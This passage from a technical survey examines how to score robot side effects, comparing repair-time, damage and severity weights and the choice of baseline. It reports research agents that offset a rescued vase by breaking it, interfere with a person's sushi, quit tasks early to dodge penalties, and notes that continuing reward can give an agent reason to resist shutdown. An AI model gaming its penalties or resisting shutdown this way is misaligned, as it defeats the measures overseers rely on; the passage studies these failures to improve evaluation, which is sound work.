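The last of these matters most for an exchange rate. The parameters determine how easily each object breaks, but don't reflect how much anyone would miss it.

### Measuring repair by attempting it

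If *w* depends on repair time, an evaluator could have a robot try to restore the scene and record how long it takes. Methods for restoring a scene come from robot learning, where someone would otherwise have to tidy up after every attempt.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) jointly trains a forward policy to attempt a task and a reset policy to return the environment to a starting state. Before each forward action, the reset policy's Q-function estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the forward policy can act. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimate is the probability of a successful reset.

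In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to learn the task. In a simulated pushing task, where the robot could knock a puck out of its own reach, the method eventually matched the reward of standard training with half as many manual resets.

Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible if the reset policy fails *N* times in a row. They call this condition necessary but not sufficient. A recoverable state that the policy hasn't learned to handle will also meet it. A poor reset policy therefore makes displacement look more permanent than it is and lowers the measured *w* towards 1.

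For scoring, the evaluator could run the reset from the end of each episode and leave the task's own object where the robot delivered it. If the reset succeeds with probability *p* and takes *k* steps when it does, the loss as a share of the loss from breakage is

1 − *p* · γ^*k*

With a 90% success rate, ten steps and a γ of 0.99, this is about 0.19. The evaluator should measure it for each object separately and add the results, because when applied to the whole scene, the formula estimates unreachability, which reaches its maximum after one breakage.

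Several laboratories already carry out most of this procedure for other reasons. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes a system for evaluating robots on long tasks. After each attempt, the system uses a language model to plan actions to restore the starting conditions, then checks whether the robot restored them. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a software agent restores a real workspace after each trial by calling prepared robot skills in sequence, though for delicate tasks it goes straight to the start of the hardest phase. If such systems logged the time spent on each object, the logs would provide repair times. Coverage would be difficult because the number of ways a scene can end up grows combinatorially with the length of the task.

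*CRONOS* (2026) uses a much simpler test, resetting the scene only when an object falls off the table or lies outside the robot's workspace. The rule needs only object positions, but it detects damage poorly. It resets the scene for a plastic cup on the floor but not for a glass that shatters on the table.

### Stating the severity in advance

Someone can also decide the weights directly. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, do this for robots whose hardware or software may fail at any moment. They divide the robot into its body, the object it carries and, if that object is a container, its contents. For each combination of a robot part and something nearby, they define a severity *S*. The expected impact of a failure is

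Σ *P*(harmful interaction if a failure occurs) · *S*

summed over all combinations. A motion planner weighs this against the cost of moving, much as the penalised reward weighs impact against the task. Hot coffee would get a higher *S* than iced water, even if the robot were equally likely to spill either.

The FailBench simulator's grades, from "minor" to "critical", describe the size of the fault that the experimenter introduces, such as a weakened joint. A fault can therefore be graded critical even if the robot is in an empty room and harms nothing.

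An earlier version of *Failing Gracefully* includes a test with explicit weights. Red objects had a severity of 10 and white objects a severity of 2, so hitting one red object counted as much as hitting five white ones. A robot arm carried an object along each of four paths 60 times, with a 25% chance of dropping it. The table compares the predicted safety cost with the average in simulation.

| Path | Predicted safety cost | Observed safety cost |
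|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The predictions identified the safest and most dangerous paths but put paths 1 and 3 in the wrong order, and the observed cost of path 2 was 13 times the prediction. Some of this may be chance, since each path had about 15 drops. Nguyen's team attributes the gaps to the model that predicts which objects a falling item would hit. Simulation could not test the severities themselves, such as whether 10 was too high, because the predicted and observed costs used the same values.

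### The three methods on runs P, Q and R

In the mug example, a glass slides 3 cm in run P, a glass breaks in run Q, and a box slides 3 cm and blocks a drawer in run R. The scores below assume that the push in run P is too gentle to damage the glass, that a robot can put either the glass or the box back in ten steps, and that γ is 0.99. The severity scale is invented and assigns 10 to a broken object, 2 to blocked access and 0 to a harmless slide.

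| Method | Run P | Run Q | Run R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage physics (health lost) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Measured restoration (share of the loss from breakage) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Stated severity | 0 | 10 | 2 |

All three methods give the broken glass the highest score. Damage physics gives runs P and R the same score because the box is undamaged, and restoration does so because the box is as easy to put back as the glass. Restoration would separate them only if the box were harder to move. Stated severity separates all three runs, but only because the person who wrote the scale anticipated blocked access.

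FailBench's version would be less precise than this scale. It assigns severity to an object and a robot part, and its simulator uses contact as a stand-in for harm, so the glass would get the same severity in runs P and Q.

Combining these methods would cover more cases than using any one alone. An evaluator could use damage physics to detect breakage, restoration to measure how long intact objects stay out of place, and a short list of severities for the few objects that people care about most. The evaluator would still have to judge the exchange rates, but each would apply to something measured.

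### Reversible by whom, and at what cost?

RR treats a glass under a sofa as lost if the robot can't reach it, even though a person could. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests the effect of reach using a simulated robot arm that moves objects around a table. In one version, an object that goes over the edge is out of reach for good. In the other, a shelf just below the edge catches it within the arm's reach. Objects left the table equally often in both versions, but learning agents that had no one to reset the scene almost always ended up stuck without the shelf and never did with it.

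A count of falls would be the same in both versions, which supports measuring recovery. But the result also means the weight assigned to an object could change when someone installs a shelf or gives the robot a longer arm.

One reply is to report two repair times, one for the robot and one for a person, and to use the person's time when the robot can't do the job. This requires weighting human effort against robot effort, since ten seconds of each are not equally valuable. Krakovna and colleagues identify a related gap in RR, whose discount factor accounts for how long it takes to reach a state but not for other drawbacks of getting there. They suggest adding a term for these. Without this term, a robot that could retrieve a spoon only by tearing out a drawer would appear to have lost almost nothing.

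### Replaceable and unique objects

A measure based on restoration gives the maximum loss to both a broken supermarket glass and a broken family heirloom, because no reset policy can mend either. A measure based on damage physics also scores them equally if they break under the same load. Neither measure accounts for the owner being able to replace the glass but not the heirloom.

Buying a replacement can be treated as a slow repair. If a new glass arrives in two days, the wait is 2,880 one-minute steps, and with γ at 0.9999 the loss is 25% of the loss from an irreplaceable object. A moved glass that someone puts back within a minute loses 0.01%. On this scale, a broken heirloom counts as four broken glasses, and a broken glass counts as about 2,500 moved ones. With γ at 0.99, the two-day wait would be indistinguishable from a permanent loss, so a discount factor suited to a robot's motions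 is unsuitable for comparing household losses.

The calculation also leaves out the price of the glass and any value the heirloom had to its owner beyond its use. Only the owner can state a severity that includes both. Severity classes may work best here, because a home contains few irreplaceable objects and their owners usually know which they are.

### Reversible changes that still matter

Some changes are harmful even though they are easy to undo. If a robot slides a walking frame two metres away from someone's bed, that person may fall when reaching for it at night. Undiscounted RR gives the change no weight because the robot could return the frame in twenty seconds, and the frame's health stays at 100.

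RR and AUP both calculate what the agent could do if it started immediately. But a robot that has no instruction to return the frame won't do so, and the person may not notice until they need it. The relevant time is therefore how long the frame stays out of place, including the time before anyone notices. In run P, the glass could stay displaced for months, but this does no harm because nobody needs it to be exactly where it was. An evaluator would need to know how long an object is likely to stay displaced and how likely someone is to need it in the meantime.

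This is a reason to keep some weight on displacement, even for changes a robot could reverse in seconds, but it doesn't justify the same weight for every object. A severity list could include a few items whose position matters, such as a walking frame, an inhaler or anything that might block a fire exit, and the other objects could be weighted by repair time.

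## The comparison state and the problem of offsetting

Most object counts use the start of the episode as their baseline. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), for example, penalizes a robot if it moves a bystander object more than 10 cm from its original position. Fan and colleagues judged movement in their real-robot videos by comparison with the first frame.

The choice of comparison state makes no difference when only the robot moves objects, because every object it leaves alone stays put. But if a person moves a cup during the episode, a count that compares the final state with the starting state rises by 1, even though the robot never touched the cup.

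Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three baselines for the state s_t that the agent has reached at step *t*:

- The *starting-state baseline* is s_0, the state at the start of the episode.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state at step *t* if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state at step *t* if the agent had acted as it did up to step *t* − 1 and then done nothing instead of taking its last action.

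Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the surroundings come to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged them, and the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange them. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging them in response to the agent's actions.

### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

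Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in two gridworlds with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent pushes the dish off the belt.

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi away, which is called *interference*. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and removing the dish from the belt prevents that loss. With either inaction baseline, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison state, so there is no loss to prevent, and the agents left the dish alone. Unreachability passed under all three baselines,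 but with the starting-state baseline it passed only because no action could return the agent to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

Later work by Krakovna and colleagues on future tasks gave a similar result. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the sushi in every episode when it had no baseline, and in none with the inaction baseline. With the neural-network approximation, it interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline.

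In Vase, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The 20-step episode continues after the rescue. With the inaction baseline, the vase in the comparison state breaks, so an intact vase can bring a penalty at every remaining step. Many agents took the vase off the belt for the reward and then put it back on to break, which is called *offsetting*.

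| Penalty used in Vase | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| RR, discounted, losses only | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
| RR, discounted, gains and losses | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
| RR, undiscounted, losses only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| RR, undiscounted, gains and losses | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
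| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Passes | Sometimes offsets | Passes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Passes | Offsets | Passes |

The stepwise baseline passes because the agent incurs a penalty for the rescue only once, at the step where it earns the reward. After that, the vase is off the belt in the comparison state as well.

Undiscounted RR that counts only losses avoids offsetting for a different reason. In the comparison state the vase is already broken, while the agent would need perhaps five steps to put the vase back and let it fall. With γ_r at 0.99, the reachability of the broken-vase state is 1 from the comparison state and 0.95 from the agent's current state. The agent is therefore penalized for a loss of 0.05 at every step until the vase breaks. With γ_r at 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, so both reachabilities are 1 and there is no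 loss. States with an intact vase are reachable only for the agent, but these are gains, which the formula sets to 0. The rescue therefore adds no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset. If the penalty includes gains, the rescue is penalized again and offsetting returns. However, undiscounted RR also ignores every other reversible change.

Turner and colleagues ran two similar tests. In Offset, the agent earns a reward of 1 for rescuing a vase from a belt. In Interference, the agent walks to a goal and can block a pallet that is moving towards a person.

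| Agent | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting state | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes |
| RR, discounted, inaction | Fails | Passes |

The three versions of attainable utility preservation (AUP) differ only in their baseline, so the baseline must cause the failures. The agent with no penalty passes both tests, which means a badly chosen penalty caused behaviour that the task reward alone did not.

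A vision-language-action (VLA) policy trained on demonstrations has no such incentives unless developers also train it on the score, but the choice of baseline still affects its ranking.

### A twin run for the table

In a simulator, an evaluator can compute the inaction baseline by restoring the starting state, holding the arm still and running the simulation for the same number of steps. In this *twin run*, a person still moves the cup and a rolling glass still rolls. The evaluator then counts the non-target objects that end more than 1 cm from their places in the twin run.

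A stepwise count takes more work. After each action, the evaluator runs the simulation with no further robot actions until every object comes to rest. The evaluator then does the same from the state in which the robot skipped that action. The distance between an object's two resting places is the displacement that the action caused. The evaluator adds these distances over the episode and counts the object if the total exceeds 1 cm. Applying the threshold to each action separately would miss a cup pushed at 10 cm per second by a robot that acts 20 times a second, because each action moves the cup only 5 mm.

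The invented cases below show the number of objects moved under each baseline. In the cases with a rolling glass, the glass starts rolling at the beginning of the episode and falls off the table unless the robot stops it.

| What happens | Starting state | Inaction (twin run) | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person moves a cup and the robot leaves it there | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A person moves a cup and the robot puts it back | 0 | 1 | 1 |
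| The glass rolls off and the robot lets it fall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot stops the glass halfway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot stops the glass, then rolls it off to land where it would have | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot pushes a cup aside and later returns it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The starting-state baseline wrongly gives a worse score to the robot that respects the person's decision about the cup than to the robot that reverses it.

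The twin run gives a score of 0 to a robot that lets the glass fall. Krakovna and colleagues accept results like this because the baseline is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause. A reader raised the same point in a comment on Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020), and asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen. Krakovna replied that specifying this usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

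Saving the glass scores 1 under all three baselines, so a count of moved objects never rewards the rescue. Under the twin run, the robot can reduce its count to 0 by rolling the glass off afterwards, as the agents in Vase did. Counting only objects that are broken in the real run but intact in the twin removes this incentive. The rescue then scores 0 from the start, so the robot gains nothing by undoing it, as with undiscounted, losses-only RR.

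### The same chance events in both runs

A twin run is a fair comparison only if chance events turn out the same way in both runs. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. They therefore want both runs in each comparison to use the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events.

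An average breakage rate can hide both the breakages a robot causes and those it prevents. Suppose that without the robot, the person would break the vase in 10 of 100 episodes. The robot blocks the person in all 10 but breaks the vase itself in 10 others. The vase breaks in 10% of episodes either way, but comparing each episode with the same episode without the robot shows that the robot saved the vase in 10 episodes and broke it in 10 others.

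Even with the same seed, a simulated person might wait for the arm to move out of the way before reaching for a cup, so the cup reaches its new place two seconds later than in the twin. If the episode ends during those two seconds, the cup counts as moved. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe a more general version of this problem in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Where small disturbances grow into large differences, almost every action leads far from the baseline, and the penalty either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to prevent harm. They also point out that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. A motionless robot blocks part of the table, so a twin run with a motionless robot can differ from one with no robot.

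Twin runs are harder to produce outside a simulator. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, describes an approximate method for studying faults. Experimenters record one normal run and several runs with a fault introduced at a set moment, keeping the starting conditions as similar as they can. Sensor readings differ slightly even before the fault, so they keep only the faulty run whose readings up to that point best match the normal run. Another option is to predict the unobserved run. *WhatIf* (2026) describes an earlier method that infers the chance events behind an observed run and replays them with a different policy, but notes that the method relies on a correct causal simulator.

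### When putting things back is free

The last case in the table, where the robot moves a cup aside and returns it, scores 0 under both the starting-state and inaction baselines. Ni and colleagues designed their training penalty to allow this. With d_t as the total distance of all non-target objects from their starting places at step *t*, the reward becomes

r′_t = r_t + λ(d_{t−1} − d_t)

The robot loses reward when it pushes an object away and regains it when the object returns. Without discounting, the sum over an episode is

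(d_0 − d_1) + (d_1 − d_2) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d_0 − d_T

Every intermediate distance cancels and d_0 is 0, so the total penalty is λ · d_T, the weight times the final displacement. Moving something therefore adds no penalty if the robot puts it back exactly where it was.

Ni and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and a λ of 15. With these settings, pushing an object 30 cm incurs a penalty of 4.5, and returning it 20 steps later recovers about 3.7 after discounting, which leaves a net penalty of about 0.8. Their trained agents moved objects and then restored them in about 5% of test episodes. People usually want this behavior, as when the ManipulaTHOR robot had to move a bowl to reach a tomato.

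The same formula would also reward a robot for reversing a person's changes. If someone moves a cup 30 cm, d rises by 0.3 and the robot loses 4.5, most of which it can recover by putting the cup back. If it then pushed a glass 30 cm the other way, the total displacement would be the same as if it had touched neither object, because the score is a net total and returning one object offsets moving another.

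Krakovna and colleagues point out a similar weakness in *empowerment*, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it would save one object and destroy another, and its empowerment might not change. RR avoids this because its gains can't cancel its losses. A count can avoid it too if the evaluator records losses and gains separately for each object.

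### Counting events during the episode

An end-of-episode count misses anything the robot disturbs and later restores. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which proposes measurements for robot policies, therefore records both each non-target object's final displacement and the length of its path. If a robot moves a glass 30 cm and then moves it straight back, the glass has a final displacement of 0 and a path length of 60 cm.

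Other evaluators flag an event as soon as it happens. In a test on a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues recorded a violation if any non-target object visibly moved or tipped at any time. This happened in 5 of 40 runs, and the robot failed the task in 4 of them. Balaji and colleagues' safe completion rate excludes any run with a damage event, even an early one. This is clearly right for damage, since a robot can't undo a break by putting the pieces back.

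For displacement, a cumulative score removes the robot's incentive to put objects back. Once the robot has bumped a glass, the flag stays at 1 even if the robot puts the glass back. Path length is worse, because returning the glass raises the score from 30 cm to 60 cm. A robot trained to minimize path length would learn to leave the glass where it ended up.

Path length can also grow when nothing important happens. If small errors in a simulator's physics shift a resting glass by 0.1 mm at each step, its path after 1,000 steps is 10 cm. A cumulative score also includes movement the robot didn't cause. If a person moves a cup 40 cm, the total path grows by 40 cm, so this score needs a comparison with the twin run as much as an end-of-episode count does.

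### Wanted restoration and harmful offsetting

Returning a cup and putting a rescued vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues argue that undoing an effect is bad when the effect is part of the task's purpose and good when it isn't. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and it should close the door behind it because the wind would otherwise knock over a vase inside.

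The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. If the agent does nothing more, the vase will stay intact when the door has not yet been opened, but will break once the agent has opened it. Closing the door makes the vase safe again. The table counts each change in whether the vase is predicted to break as 1, without discounting.

| Scoring rule | Agent closes the door | Agent leaves it open |
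|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, gains and losses | 2 | 1 |

Opening the door is a loss and closing it is a gain. If the evaluator added them with opposite signs, they would cancel, as the distances do in Ni's formula, and the result would equal the comparison with the twin run. The stepwise baseline prevents this cancelling, which stops the agent from offsetting the rescue of a vase but also removes its reason to close the door. If gains are penalized too, the agent does better by leaving the door open. In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong calls the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent because a broken vase counts as damage before the agent opens the door and as the normal outcome one step later.

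For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues came to recommend the inaction baseline, despite the offsetting it caused in Vase. To prevent harmful offsetting, they suggest giving the task reward in every state where the task is complete, instead of only at the moment of completion. An agent that put the vase back on the belt would then lose reward. Benchmarks that check success in the final state already work this way, since a robot that delivers a mug and then returns it to the table fails the task.

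Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh the side effects of reaching or staying in those states.
- Many tasks have no distinct end state and instead give rewards throughout the episode.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being shut down.

They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. The first and third objections concern what an agent learns to do, so they matter less to an evaluator who only scores finished episodes. The second objection applies to both learning and scoring, because a robot told to keep a kitchen tidy never reaches a final state for the evaluator to check.

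Vika had also suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the comparison starts from that state, and doing nothing leaves the vase safe. This needs no continuing reward, so it would avoid the shutdown problem, but it requires a task with only occasional rewards. It can also discourage the agent from putting things back when it should. If a robot pushes a box aside to deliver a mug, the baseline restarts at delivery with the box in its new place, so the robot has no reason to return it.

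Lindner and colleagues propose a causal approach instead. The designer would use a graph of what causes what to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, then forbid the agent to undo them while letting it undo anything else. Suppose a robot has to prop up a sagging shelf. In the twin run, the shelf collapses and five cups fall, so the count is 5 even though the robot touched only the prop. Excluding the task's object from the count would remove the prop but not the cups. In a causal graph, the cups' safety would be marked as a consequence of the task, but somebody would have to supply the graph. The proposal covers only tasks with a distinct goal state.

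### A glass left at the edge

Some damage occurs only after the robot has finished. If it leaves a glass rolling slowly towards the edge of the table, the glass may still be intact when the episode ends. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. The vase hits the ground many steps later, and by then a simple stepwise comparison treats the broken vase as the default outcome.

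The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. The stepwise count for the table already included one. Turner and colleagues compared rollouts at a single later moment, up to nine steps ahead, so their comparison would miss anything that happened afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all future steps, giving later ones less weight, so a permanent loss that begins *k* steps after the action counts for γ^*k* of an immediate one. With γ at 0.99, a glass that breaks 100 steps later counts for 37% of one that breaks at once.

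For an end-of-episode count, the evaluator can let both the real run and the twin continue until everything comes to rest, much as SafeLife's evaluators did. This catches the rolling glass but misses one balanced with its base half over the edge. That glass stays put in the simulation, but in a real kitchen somebody will eventually bump the table and may knock it off.

Lindner and colleagues discuss Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single runs, which suits this case. As of 2021, they knew of no method that had implemented it. In the table example, an evaluator could apply the same 100 small random nudges to the final states of the real run and the twin. If the glass falls after 12 nudges in the real run and 1 in the twin, the robot has added 0.11 expected breakages. This result depends on the strength of the nudges, so the evaluator should report that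 strength with the score. Using the same nudges for both states preserves the matching that plain averages lose.

### Doing nothing with a glass in the gripper

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no impact beyond that of a crash, so the stepwise baseline does not penalize the spill.

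A robot arm has the same problem when it holds something. A no-op could keep the joints and gripper where they are, or it could cut the power, which would make some robots let go of the object. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as the agent being off for that step, which could mean either. Suppose the robot lifts a bystander glass out of its way, and the evaluator counts breakages using the stepwise baseline with rollouts, scoring only losses.

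| Action | No-op that keeps holding | No-op that lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the glass | 0 | 1 |
| Carries it across the table | 0 | 0 |
| Then drops it | 1 | 0 |
| Or sets it down safely | 0 | 0 |

If the no-op means letting go of the glass, the robot's score rises by 1 as soon as it lifts the glass, because the glass would fall if the robot stopped there. Dropping the glass after that adds nothing to the score, since a fall is already the default, so a careless robot finishes with the same score of 1 as a careful one. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar fault in rollouts that allow the agent no further actions, where an agent may jump but can't plan its landing. They suggest using other policies in the rollout, such as the agent's own, which would let this robot set the glass down.

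A no-op that keeps holding gives sensible scores here but fails during pouring. If the arm freezes with a jug tilted over a cup, the water keeps flowing and floods the table. The flood becomes the default, so the stepwise baseline gives no penalty for causing it. A better default would be to turn the jug upright and then hold still. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest that the car could follow the road by default, but they warn that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. Turner, commenting on Vika's post, suggests replacing the no-op with a simpler policy trained to represent what would normally happen.

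Starting the twin run at the beginning of the episode avoids most of these difficulties, because the gripper is usually empty then. The evaluator has to keep the twin still in the simulator, since the VLA policies that Jang's team tested kept moving even when their instruction was empty. The problem returns if a person hands the robot a full cup before the episode begins. A twin that lets go would spill the cup at once, and the real robot could then spill it without raising its count.

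## Why disturbance penalties favour policies that do less

A robot that never moves has an object count of 0 if nothing else moves the objects. If its count is measured relative to a run with a motionless robot, the result is 0 even when something else does move them. Since no count can fall below 0, a benchmark that ranks policies by object count alone gives the top rank to a policy that never moves. Impact measures can also be designed so that inaction brings no penalty, which is partly why Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise inaction baseline.

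If developers include the count of moved and broken objects in a robot's training reward, the robot may learn to do less, though a better training method can prevent this. If evaluators use the count to compare finished policies, a policy that attempts little can rank above one that does its job, and preventing that requires a better score.

### Agents that learned to stop early

In a 2021 study, Ni and colleagues trained 20 agents on a fetch-and-carry task with a displacement penalty from the start, five for each of four versions of the training method. An episode lasted at most 200 steps, and the robot could end it at any time. Sixteen of the 20 agents succeeded in fewer than 10% of test episodes.

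These sixteen agents picked up the target in 94.1% of episodes, which earned them a bonus, and then ended the episode within about seven steps. By stopping there, they avoided the risk of knocking something over while carrying the target across the kitchen.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged the agents from exploring. To illustrate how this could happen with invented figures, suppose that delivering the object earns a reward of 10, and that carrying it displaces other objects by 30 cm, which brings a penalty of 4.5. A beginner that delivers the object in 10% of attempts gains an average of 1 per attempt and loses 4.5, so it does better to stop after the pick-up. An agent that delivers it in 80% of attempts gains 8 and loses 4.5, so it does better to carry on, and it can then learn to hit fewer things. The break-even success rate is 45%, and an agent that faces the penalty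 from the start may give up long before reaching it.

The experimenters therefore trained agents in two stages, first for 20 million steps without the penalty and then for 25 million with it. The table compares this method with others that also trained for 45 million steps. Each row shows the average for five agents, tested in new kitchens with new kinds of object, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

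| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Share of successes without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, initial weight 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% | 49% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, initial weight 15 | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Penalty in the second stage only | 80.1% | 46.5% | 58% |

Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered even the score it was meant to raise, from 35.5% to 10.5%. Two-stage training raised that score by 11 points and lowered the success rate by only 2.6 points.

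When the penalty applied from the start of training, the version that also taught agents to predict which actions would disturb something did worst, at 1.4% success. With two-stage training, also learning to predict disturbances gave 81.3% success, the highest of the four versions. Perhaps an agent that can foresee a collision but can't yet deliver the object has even more reason to stop, though five agents per version are too few to be sure.

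PPO-Lagrangian is a common method in safe reinforcement learning that adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. The designer sets a limit on disturbance, and the weight rises while the agent exceeds it. Ni and colleagues set the limit at zero, which gives the update

λ_{k+1} = max(λ_k + η · J, 0)

where J is the expected discounted displacement under the current policy and η sets the size of the adjustment. J can't be negative, because an object has to move away before it can come back, and discounting gives the return less weight than the departure. The weight can therefore rise or stay level but never fall. An agent that begins at 15 always faces at least the weight that made most of the other agents give up. A limit above zero would let the weight fall again once the agent disturbed little enough, as it does under the rule that Overman and Bayati proposed.

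### When inaction is the best policy

Ni and colleagues call early stopping a bad local optimum, meaning that better policies existed under the same reward but the agents didn't find them. If the penalty is heavy enough, however, early stopping may be the optimal policy.

Turner and colleagues found an exact threshold for this in their gridworld tests of attainable utility preservation (AUP). Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. After that, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so all its auxiliary Q-values fall to 0. The penalty then equals the sum of what those Q-values would have been after a no-op, which is also the scaling term. Dividing one by the other gives 1, so the reward for reaching the goal is

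1 − λ

At the default λ of 0.67, the agent nets 0.33 by reaching the goal. At a λ of 1.5, it would lose 0.5 by doing so, while waiting carries no penalty. With λ above 1, the agent therefore never ends the episode by reaching the goal. The scaling term makes this threshold the same in every gridworld and for every random set of auxiliary rewards.

The agent avoids finishing because finishing ends the episode, whether or not it has broken anything on the way. A robot that stays switched on after delivering a mug keeps most of its options, so the same threshold need not apply to it. Choosing a weight is still difficult, though. In the off-switch test, the model-free version of AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

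Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could lower the penalty weight λ until the agent becomes effective. A designer who starts with a high λ will see an idle agent before a dangerous one, so the preference for inaction provides a safety margin if somebody checks the agent's behaviour at each value.

### Damage penalties that did not stop the robot

An agent penalised from the start doesn't always give up. In 2026, Balaji and colleagues trained simulated robots on a task reward minus a weighted penalty for the health that objects lost. The table shows how often the robots completed the task safely.

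| Task | Training method | Baseline | With the damage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a plate | From scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |
| Move a cup of water | Fine-tuning a policy that had learned from demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Shelve a cereal box | Steering such a policy without changing its weights | 13% | 33% |

In the plate task, the baseline agent learned from the task reward alone. Inactivity can't explain the result with the penalty, because a robot that leaves the plate where it is has a safe completion rate of 0.

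The kind of penalty may explain part of the contrast with the kitchen agents. The damage formulas subtract nothing until the load on an object exceeds its limit, so an agent that is still learning can bump into things and slide them about without penalty. The agents of Ni and colleagues lost reward for every centimetre they moved an object. They also had to find their way around a kitchen, and they could end an episode at will. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, and the plate experiment covers only one task, so it's unclear which condition mattered most.

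Developers can also avoid the incentive to do less by training on careful demonstrations. If every demonstration completes the task, the robot has no example of giving up to copy. Li and colleagues trained one copy of the VLA policy π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations from clean scenes and another on 8,000 from cluttered scenes, where the demonstrated motion steers around obstacles. On 12 tasks in clutter, the copy trained on clean scenes succeeded in 23.8% of episodes, and in 15.8% without a collision. The copy trained on cluttered scenes succeeded in 55.4%, and in 38.3% without a collision. The second copy succeeded much more often, but the share of its successes that involved a collision was only slightly lower, at 31% compared with 34%.

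### Ranking finished policies

Suppose an evaluator runs two policies for 100 episodes each. Policy A succeeds 80 times and disturbs 40 objects, while policy B succeeds 10 times and disturbs 10 objects. A third robot stays still, so it never succeeds and disturbs nothing. The table ranks these invented results in several ways. In it, *w* is now the number of successes that one disturbed object cancels out.

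| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Still robot | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed objects per episode | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | Still robot |
| Disturbed objects per success | 0.5 | 1 | Undefined | Policy A |
| Successes − *w* · objects, *w* = 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 0 | Policy A |
| Successes − *w* · objects, *w* = 1.5 | 20 | −5 | 0 | Policy A |
| Successes − *w* · objects, *w* = 3 | −40 | −20 | 0 | Still robot |

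Policy A's combined score is 80 − 40*w*, so it beats the still robot only when *w* is below 2. This break-even weight is the policy's number of successes per disturbed object, which is only 1 for policy B.

The robot that stays still sometimes deserves to rank first. If every disturbed object were a shattered heirloom, few owners would accept 40 of them in exchange for 80 fetched mugs, and they would be right to leave the robot off. But a raw count of disturbed objects ranks the still robot first whatever the objects are, because it leaves out successes. This is equivalent to making *w* infinite.

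Policy B doesn't rank first at any weight. Its raw count of disturbed objects is a quarter of policy A's, but only because it gets less done. An owner who wants few disturbances could do better by running policy A in one episode out of eight and leaving the robot off in the others. That would average 10 successes, the same as policy B, with only 5 disturbed objects.

### A warning from driving scores

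A score that multiplies progress by a penalty can still reward stopping early, even though a robot that makes no progress scores 0. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes this problem on the public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator. Version 2.0 of the leaderboard multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, so agents could benefit from stopping before they collected more penalties.

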